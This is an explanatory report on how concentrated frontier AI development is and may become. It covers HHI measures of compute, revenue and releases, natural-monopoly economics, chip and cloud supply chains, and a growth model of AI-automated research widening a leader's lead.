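# Market concentration versus dispersion of frontier AI development

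## What concentration means and how concentrated frontier AI is today

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as any that exist at the time. In late 2026 the five with the most computing power are probably all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (the AI laboratory of Facebook's parent company) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, uses the term more broadly. Its definition in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also includes developers with fewer resources that compete globally on capability, such as the leading Chinese laboratories.

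Frontier AI development is concentrated when a few developers hold most of the capability, computing power or revenue, and dispersed when many independent developers hold comparable capability. Economists mostly study concentration for its effects on prices and innovation. People who worry about an AI catastrophe have another reason to care, because the number of developers may change how cautiously each one works and how much power any one of them can gather.

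Developers depend on a chain of suppliers. Chip companies such as Nvidia sell specialised processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft install these in data centres and rent out compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Developers use this compute to build models, and application companies build products on top, such as coding assistants and customer service tools. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, counts data as a separate layer. Some firms work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

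### How many and how fast

The number of developers and the speed at which they advance are separate choices, since a lone developer could hurry and fifty could all go slowly. People often conflate the two because they fear a race, in which the reward for arriving first leads developers to give up caution for speed. A race needs at least two developers, but this does not mean that fewer developers would make slower progress or that slower progress requires fewer developers.

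People argue for four approaches. Some want a joint project, a single national or international effort that replaces or absorbs competing frontier developers. Some would keep a few developers and have them practise pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Others want many developers, all moving fast, so that none gets far ahead. Others want a pause, which would halt the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. None of these approaches is fully specified. For example, a joint project could run at any speed, and a pause leaves open how many developers there will be when training resumes. Competitors that agree to slow down together may need an antitrust waiver, which is legal permission for agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid.

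Economic and technical forces help determine the number of developers. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more firms could, and rising training costs might push frontier AI toward that. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might do the same if it lets the leading developer get further ahead. Copying works against concentration by shortening the lag, the time by which one developer or class of models trails the leader in reaching the same capability. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its capability.

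### The standard index

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The recipe in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) is to square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. Take four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index ranges from near 0, for a market of very many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this four-firm market, at 3,000, is highly concentrated. If the two smallest firms merged, 30² = 900 would replace 400 and 100 in the sum, raising the index by 400 points to 3,400. The agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance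 market power if it adds more than 100 points.

The index squares market shares to give large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here 3.3. Choosing what to measure shares of is much harder than the arithmetic, and for frontier AI that choice largely determines how concentrated the market appears.

### Counting models and developers

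Frontier AI looks dispersed when measured by model releases. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in the layers of the AI supply chain on the HHI scale and reports an index of about 490 for frontier model developers in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. Similarly, the OECD counted 9 developers offering language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

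The same OECD brief also gives a smaller count, of developers with a model that offers the highest performance available at its price. That count rose from 2 to 8 over three years. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because of its entry costs, but finds the lead highly contested, with most models staying the best at their price for only a few months. The figure of 8 presumably overstates the number of developers at the very top, because a cheap model can qualify without performing as well as the best expensive ones.

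The number of models a company releases is a poor guide to whether it can train the strongest one. The index gives each model in the sample the same weight, so a company that releases six mid-sized models in a year has six times the share of a company that releases one flagship. Training compute gives a very different ranking. In December 2026, Our World in Data charted Epoch AI's database of 1,102 notable models. The seven with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶). Training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. On that trend, a developer that can only match the leader's training run of a year ago uses less than a quarter of the leader's present compute.

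The compute ranking is also incomplete, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic does not appear in the top seven, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's training runs may be among the missing figures, or it may get more capability out of less compute. The public data do not show which, but they do show that it spends heavily. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its bill for compute and infrastructure at $433 million in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a sum few of the OECD's 47 developers could pay.

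### Counting countries

The same releases are concentrated when grouped by country. Akimitsu finds that the index by developer nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to going from 3.4 equal-sized countries to 1.8. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample, American organisations released 68, and those from all other countries released 17.

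The 2026 figure is less reliable than the others, as Akimitsu acknowledges, because it rests on 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give 5,539. Moving one model from the largest group to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The finding that two countries dominate seems safe because the full-year counts support it, but the size of the latest jump seems unreliable.

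Bogaart and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two shares alone give an HHI of 72² + 10² = 5,284, close to Akimitsu's figure for releases in 2026. Because an HHI doesn't show who holds the large share, two measures can agree on how concentrated the field is even when they rank countries differently, as the 2025 release counts put China first and the compute shares put it a distant second.

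### Counting usage and cloud services

Akimitsu measured usage by each provider's share of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of the traffic, no other reached 16%, and the index was 1,149. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity and American developers for 33%. Akimitsu describes this market as fragmented, although it would count as moderately concentrated under the US guidelines.

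The OpenRouter data also covers only one platform on one day. People who use a routing service are presumably those most willing to switch models, and the data leaves out anyone who uses only ChatGPT. OpenAI alone serves around one billion users. The OpenRouter shares are decent evidence that customers who want to switch can do so, but a weak estimate of who supplies the world's AI use.

The cloud layer scores 1,410, with the top three companies holding 63% of revenue in 2025. The OECD brief gives 74% for the three major providers in 2023. The difference probably reflects how each source defined the market more than a real fall in concentration, because ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns roughly a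 quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Further up the supply chain, in advanced chip production, Akimitsu's scores range from 4,000 to the maximum of 10,000.

### Counting compute and revenue

Who can train frontier models depends more on who uses compute than on who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that the five largest developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the peak speed of a mixed fleet of chips.

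| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

If these five were the whole market, its index would be about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. But they used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating total at around 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. In an index based on that total, the five fleets contribute only about 325 points. The rest of the compute runs recommendation systems, image generators, smaller language models and much else.

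For the question of who could train the next leading model, 2,200 seems closer to the truth because it excludes chips used for other work, such as ranking Instagram posts. It is still too high because it leaves out the Chinese developers. Google and Meta could also change which chips count by reassigning some from other work to their AI laboratories, and a single contract can shift the shares. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, whose capacity of about 300,000 H100 equivalents is listed under SpaceXAI in the table.

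The trend points towards concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were probably growing faster than the total. In an illustration that Epoch AI labels naïve, two leaders start with a combined 20% of compute and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. The rate of chip production would limit their growth long before then.

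Revenue is the hardest of these to turn into an index. The OECD notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain, so an index for the whole market would be guesswork. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only competitors, the index would be at least 5,000, but the market includes others. Positions also change fast. Anthropic began 2025 at $1 billion in annualised revenue, ended it at $9 billion and had overtaken OpenAI by the following summer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI at over $40 billion in August 2026 and cites a report of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. A month later OpenAI was nearing $70 billion, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), so it had apparently drawn level again.

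### What an index leaves out

A snapshot of market shares misses this sort of movement. It also doesn't show why a share is high. The reason may be that an efficient firm has won customers, a caution that Akimitsu takes from the economist Carl Shapiro. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) instead proposes a dashboard with separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Their weights would differ across technologies and over time. The dashboard would suit AI better than any single number, but somebody would have to choose the weights. It would also be a tool only for judging competition. Two developers with equal revenue and equal compute may differ greatly in how carefully they test a model before release, which market shares don't measure.

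Today's market structure could still change. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. All four carry a risk of excessive concentration, though in different layers of the market, and chip and compute suppliers do well in each. The big frontier developers earn the profits their valuations assume only if models stay distinct and entry costs stay high.

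## What it costs to enter, and who controls chips, cloud and capital

A developer has to pay for chips, staff and data before it has anything to sell. Once it has trained a model, copying the file to another data centre costs almost nothing. Economists associate high starting costs and cheap copies with monopoly, and in 2023 some of them expected this pattern to leave only one or a few developers at the frontier. The outcome depends on how fast the cost of entry rises compared with what customers will pay, and on the firms that own the chips and data centres, which can choose whom to supply.

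### The natural-monopoly test

To test whether one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several, write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, and split Q into two parts that separate firms could produce. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every such split,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call a cost function subadditive when one firm can produce a given output at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Suppose a model costs F to train and c to run per query. One firm that answers all Q queries spends F + cQ. Two firms that share the queries spend 2F + cQ in total because each trains its own model, so one firm is cheaper for any F above zero.

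*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the fixed cost of training a model is small compared with demand. It estimates that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and running ChatGPT around $5 billion, against expected OpenAI revenue of more than $13 billion for 2025. On those figures, one firm could serve ChatGPT's customers for $6 billion. Five firms that each trained a comparable model and split the customers would spend $10 billion, which is two thirds more but still less than the revenue. The market could therefore meet the cost test for a natural monopoly, because one firm can serve it for less than several can, and still support several firms. The figures show that society can afford duplicate training runs, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

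Their point about capacity is a better objection to the test itself. When a factory is at capacity, expanding it may cost at least as much as having a second firm build another. Data centres have the same kind of limit, although trained models don't. A developer that has used up the chips and electricity it can get at normal prices pays more for each extra query, and a rival with spare chips may then be able to serve that query for less.

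A market that passes the cost test can still attract entrants. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, an introduction to the theory, adds the condition that entry must be unprofitable. It attributes the barrier to sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. A training run is a sunk cost once rivals have overtaken the model. Chips are less of a sunk cost as long as others want them (SpaceXAI could rent out Colossus 1 to Anthropic), so an entrant that fails may lose much less than it spent.

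### How the case for natural monopoly changed

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made the best-known economic case that the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly. They cited the high cost of training and low cost of copying models, the advantages of moving first, and the scarcity of chips, data and skilled staff. They also pointed to economies of scope, since a company can adapt one model to many industries. They expected intense competition only behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals at the time, and Vipra and Korinek softened their case as the market changed.

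By April 2024, Google's Gemini had caught up with GPT-4. In a conference draft that month, Korinek and Vipra now predicted a tendency towards "concentration" and a two-tier market, with a few well-funded developers that have some market power above many competitors. Seven months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 developers whose models beat the original GPT-4. They described the competition as fierce and treated concentration as a future risk. They argued that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that the market is growing too, and they did not know whether costs or the market would grow faster.

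Korinek and Vipra compared AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few with large profits. AI has similar economies of scale, and its users are also slow to switch. But a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins, and Korinek and Vipra did not think user data was the main source of better models. Goldstein and Salib think user data matters even less now. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, so a developer needs good practice environments more than a huge user base. Korinek and Vipra worry more about a different feedback loop, in which the leader's better models speed up its own research.

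*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), published by the US research institute RAND, is a more formal evaluation. It assesses the market on economies of scale and scope, sunk costs, network effects and whether the products are interchangeable, adapting these general criteria to the way developers produce models. It covers the market as it stood at the time, whereas Korinek and Vipra mostly asked where rising costs would lead, so a market that does not meet RAND's criteria for natural monopoly could still be heading towards monopoly.

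Whether the products are interchangeable is the hardest criterion to judge. If programmers need one model and lawyers another, a single firm cannot serve both just by running one model cheaply. Korinek and Vipra treated the leading models as close substitutes because, in rankings based on users' votes, the top model had only a 58% chance of beating the fourth. But an average near one half could also result from two groups of users with strong and opposite preferences.

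The RAND study also classed the compute for running models as a less significant cost than training, a judgment that is probably out of date. According to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but AI agents use far more tokens (the units of text that models process) for each task. When customers use more compute, training is a smaller share of total cost, which weakens the case for natural monopoly.

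### How many firms a market can support

A textbook model of competition makes the race between costs and market size easier to see. In the Cournot model, n identical firms each choose how much to sell, and their combined sales Q set the price, P = a − bQ. Each unit costs c to produce. When every firm has chosen its best output given what the others sell, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and earns a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives its profit before fixed costs:

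profit per firm = S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S measures the size of the market. The square appears because another competitor reduces both the margin and each firm's sales. Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost F, so entry stops near

n = √(S/F) − 1

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | √(S/F) | Firms the market supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
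| 625 | 25 | 5 | 4 |

The number of firms depends only on the ratio of market size (S) to fixed cost (F). Raising F from 4 to 25 reduces the number of firms from four to one, and multiplying S by 6.25 then brings it back to four.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training runs grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years. If F grew at that rate while S stayed constant, a market with room for four firms would have room for one after a year and for none after two. But revenue has recently grown faster than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose ninefold during 2025. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for S, which also depends on the cost of serving customers, but such growth helps explain why several developers can still afford to develop frontier models.

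The result also depends on how hard firms compete on price. Korinek and Vipra thought pricing in 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms that sell the same product undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of running it. Two such firms would earn nothing towards the cost of training, so in the long run only one could survive.

Falling prices are therefore ambiguous evidence of lasting competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for its successor, GPT-5. They read this as a sign of healthy competition, and it probably is, though some of the fall presumably reflects cheaper computing. But if price cuts prevent developers from recovering their training costs, fierce competition may eventually leave fewer of them. Until then, the weaker ones depend on patient investors or on customers who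 prefer their models.

### When firms choose the cost of entry

The model treats F as given. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), studied industries in which firms choose it, for example by advertising heavily so that customers prefer their brand. He called these costs endogenous sunk costs. Outspending rivals is more rewarding in a bigger market, so the cost of staying competitive rises with the size of the market. If F is always 4% of S, as in the first and third rows of the table, the market supports √(1/0.04) − 1 = 4 firms at any size.

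Frontier AI seems to fit this description. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its training compute, which makes the benefit of spending more unusually predictable. Rivals also respond to each other. OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months, several of them soon after another developer took first place in the rankings. A newcomer therefore has to match what the best-funded developers choose to spend, which will rise if the market grows.

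The same scaling laws limit the advantage of outspending everyone else. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so a developer with a much smaller budget can come fairly close in performance. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to reach this year would cost about $350 million next year.

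DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had cost. That figure excludes the cost of the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the run without repeating the research. That is true of V3, but a developer that wants to stay near the frontier as it advances has to keep paying for new research or copying other people's.

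A lot therefore depends on how much more customers will pay for the best model than for one that is slightly worse. If they will pay a lot more, spending contests could limit the frontier to a few developers however large the market becomes; otherwise, the leaders will struggle to recover their costs. Customers with very hard or valuable tasks probably will pay more, and many others will not, which would produce something like the two tiers that Korinek and Vipra predicted in April 2024.

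### What developers and their backers spend

Estimates of training costs are rough even for old models. In an April 2024 draft, Korinek and Vipra estimated that Google's Gemini cost about $630 million, three quarters of it for compute. In their November version, they put the compute for Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the series, at $130 million. If spending kept growing 3.1-fold a year from 2023, the first estimate implies about $14 billion of compute for a leading training run in 2026 and the second about $4 billion. Neither includes the trial runs before the final one, so both understate what a developer must spend to compete.

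Figures for the data centres are firmer. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to make about $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. It also reports that more than 3,000 data centres were planned or under construction in the United States. By October, even without Oracle, the companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

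Developers that rent their compute take on long-term spending commitments. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, and Anthropic has to grow a great deal to pay for them comfortably.

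The filing also shows that Anthropic's revenue is now growing only slightly faster than its spending on compute. Revenue grew by about 47% from the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by 4.7, while compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Another slowdown like the last one would leave revenue growing more slowly than that spending. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

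Few organisations can raise money on this scale. People disagree about whether private investors can keep providing it, so *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sets out possible futures according to who pays for training. So far they have, and much of the money comes from the developers' own suppliers. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026 with investments from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They see nothing unusual in this, since capital generally comes from earlier successful ventures and the investors do not own the developers outright. But a supplier that owns part of a developer has a reason to favour that developer over new entrants.

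### Who makes the chips

Chip supply is much more concentrated than AI development. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Akimitsu reports concentration at individual steps in making such chips, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Three firms supply essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory, for an HHI of 4,174. Taiwan's TSMC does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, for an HHI of 8,100. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so lithography has the maximum HHI of 10,000.

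A monopoly in chips does not by itself create a monopoly in models. Nvidia would rather sell to ten rival developers than depend on one that could demand lower prices. But high chip prices raise F for everyone, which hurts small entrants most. When chips are scarce, the seller also has to decide who gets them first, and a customer that can order years ahead is attractive.

Akimitsu argues that the danger at the start of the supply chain is losing supply altogether, because the inputs are too small a share of the final cost for their price to matter much. This seems right for gallium, nearly all of which is refined in China, and perhaps for packaging. It is less true of finished AI chips, whose price matters more because compute is the largest cost of training a model. Akimitsu also finds that mineral production is concentrated because of where companies built refineries, so new refineries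 could reduce the concentration. National competition authorities have little power over foreign suppliers, and governments mostly use industrial policy and export controls instead.

Nvidia faces more competition in chips than it used to. Google trains its models on its own processors, and Amazon and Microsoft also design chips. Goldstein and Salib count Google's processors as a new entry into Nvidia's market. But these companies already run the largest clouds, so a less concentrated chip market may still leave the same few firms in control of compute.

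### Cloud firms as suppliers, investors and rivals

In a typical partnership, a cloud company invests in a developer, which spends much of the money on that company's servers, so part of the investment comes back as revenue. The cloud company also trains its own models. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power while also competing with it.

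These ties can help a new developer. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic compute that neither could have built alone. Economists also commonly argue that combining a supplier with its customer can lower prices, because two separate firms with market power each add a markup and the final buyer pays both. But a supplier that is also a rival can squeeze the developer that depends on it. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. Investors can face restrictions too, as when OpenAI asked backers in its October 2024 funding round not to invest in its rivals.

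In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. KubeDojo's *The Monopoly* describes this kind of inquiry as an information-gathering study, separate from enforcement. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. They also found that the developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services.

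The staff identified three possible harms. Other developers might find it harder to get compute and engineers, the partners might find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might see sensitive technical and business information that their rivals could not. The staff presented these as areas to watch and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Contracts have since shifted from exclusive terms towards "primary partner" arrangements and non-exclusive licences, according to KubeDojo. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right too in October, when OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft's main cloud rival and an investor in Anthropic, could then take part in OpenAI's 2026 funding round.

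This has made the leading developers less dependent on any one supplier, but it helps newcomers much less. A cloud company with limited capacity can sell it years in advance to OpenAI or Anthropic, leaving newcomers to buy what remains, often at a higher price. A long contract that covers enough of the available chips can exclude rivals almost as well as an exclusive one.

### What a bust would do

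Contracts like these also make developers vulnerable if demand is lower than expected. In the entry model, a bust is a sudden fall in S. New firms would stop entering, and existing firms would still owe the spending they had committed to. Those without other income might have to sell their assets, merge or close.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* (February 2026) that the market was consolidating around a few dominant firms. He warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026) that a bust like that of the railroads could let these firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

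The comparison is with the American crash of 1873. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank set off a five-year depression and bankrupted more than 100 railroads. Tiarsmith also reports a Brookings projection that AI investment will be an even larger share of the economy than railroad investment was. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railroad mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. This supports Wheeler's warning only loosely, because that figure dates from some three decades after the crash, and another crash in 1893 bankrupted many more railroads in between.

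AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas the buyer of a bankrupt railroad got a route that would be useful for decades. A fire sale of chips might still help new developers by making compute cheap. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could survive a bust and support later innovation, if regulation allows it, but thinks the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time.

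Large firms have already absorbed smaller developers without a bust. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a developer competing near the frontier, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three deals. In a bust, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could keep paying for AI out of their other profits. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on outside capital, so even these leading developers might be absorbed.

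The record of new entrants is the best reason to doubt that a few incumbents will dominate frontier AI. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI was a small laboratory and Anthropic did not exist, yet both later overtook Google. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model among the top three in the rankings that Korinek and Vipra used. They took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the frontier.

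All of these developers entered while investors were eager and training runs cost far less than they do now, so their success is weak evidence about whether others could enter after a crash, and one of them, xAI, did not stay independent.

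## Whether AI-automated research lets the leader pull away

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier when people did nearly all AI research. A leading developer can now use its best model to help build the next one, and rivals cannot use that model until the developer releases it. If the model helps enough, even a well-funded newcomer might never catch up.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a developer gives a newly trained model to its own researchers. The model writes code, sets up experiments, monitors training runs and suggests what to try next. The researchers find improvements sooner, so the next model arrives earlier, and they use it to build the one after that. In full recursive self-improvement, the models would do the research without people.

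The leader gets each model first, so it may seem obvious that its lead must grow. But the follower goes through the same loop a little later. A simple growth equation helps show when the gap widens:

dA/dt = k·A^φ

Here A is capability, meaning roughly how much research a developer's models can do, and k stands for everything else that speeds up progress, such as staff and chips. The exponent φ (phi) is the net effect of present capability on further progress. Better models raise it by doing more research, and it falls if improvements get harder to find. Starting from A = 1, the solutions are

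A = e^(kt) if φ = 1

A = [1 + (1 − φ)kt]^(1/(1 − φ)) if φ ≠ 1

Two developers with the same k and φ follow the same curve, one behind the other, so the time lag between them stays constant, but the ratio of their capabilities can change a lot. The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's for a three-month lag, with k = 1 per year and the follower starting at A = 1.

| φ | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months |
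|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 4.00 |

The ratio shrinks if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1 and grows if φ is above 1. In the last row, the follower improves 16-fold in 18 months and keeps accelerating, yet the leader's capability goes from 1.3 times the follower's to four times. Under the equation, the leader's capability becomes infinite three months later, so something the equation leaves out must slow growth before then.

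The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Twice the score on a benchmark index doesn't necessarily mean twice as much research, whereas a lag of three months means the same thing on any scale. The lag is therefore easier to measure, but it can hide a growing gap.

### Unequal resources and copying

Real developers do not have the same k. If the leader's k is higher by a constant factor, the lag grows by 1 − k(follower)/k(leader) years per year, whatever φ is. A 20% advantage in k adds two months of lag each year, and a twofold advantage adds six months.

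Compute is a large part of k, and it grows so fast that a follower may have more compute today than the leader had when it reached the follower's current capability. Suppose k depends only on compute and every developer's compute quadruples each year, as Anthropic's compute spending has. A follower with half the leader's compute then has what the leader had six months ago, and its lag tends towards six months. By this measure, Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put Anthropic's compute a little over three months behind OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's about nine months behind. Anthropic has since set the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so k evidently depends on much more than compute.

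Revenue adds a second loop, because better models bring in customers whose payments buy more compute. If this makes k grow in proportion to A^ρ, the exponent in the equation becomes φ + ρ. With φ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.3, the sum is 1.1, so revenue would push growth past a threshold that the research loop alone would not reach. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, describes such a loop at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their early success attracted investment, customers and talented staff, which gave them a lead before AI tools had much effect on research speed.

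Copying works in the follower's favour. Suppose that the follower also gains s·(A(leader) − A(follower)) per year from the leader's published results, products and former staff. With φ = 1, the ratio then settles at

1 + (k(leader) − k(follower))/s

If the leader's k is 1.2, the follower's is 1.0 and s is 0.5, the leader ends up 1.4 times as capable as the follower and gets no further ahead. If φ is above 1, the leader's growth rate keeps rising, so copying at a constant rate eventually won't stop the gap from widening. Copying would have to speed up too, perhaps with help from the follower's own AI agents.

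### How much research AI does now

Nobody has measured φ directly. Developers instead report how much research their models do, and each measures this differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's estimate weights tasks by how long people would need to do them, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

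Even if that 26% took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from help with the tasks people still lead.

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing more suitable ones. Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

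AI agents can be used heavily in research without setting its direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but that high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November follow-up complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic found improvement in a narrower test of judgment, which compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%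 of its own code*.

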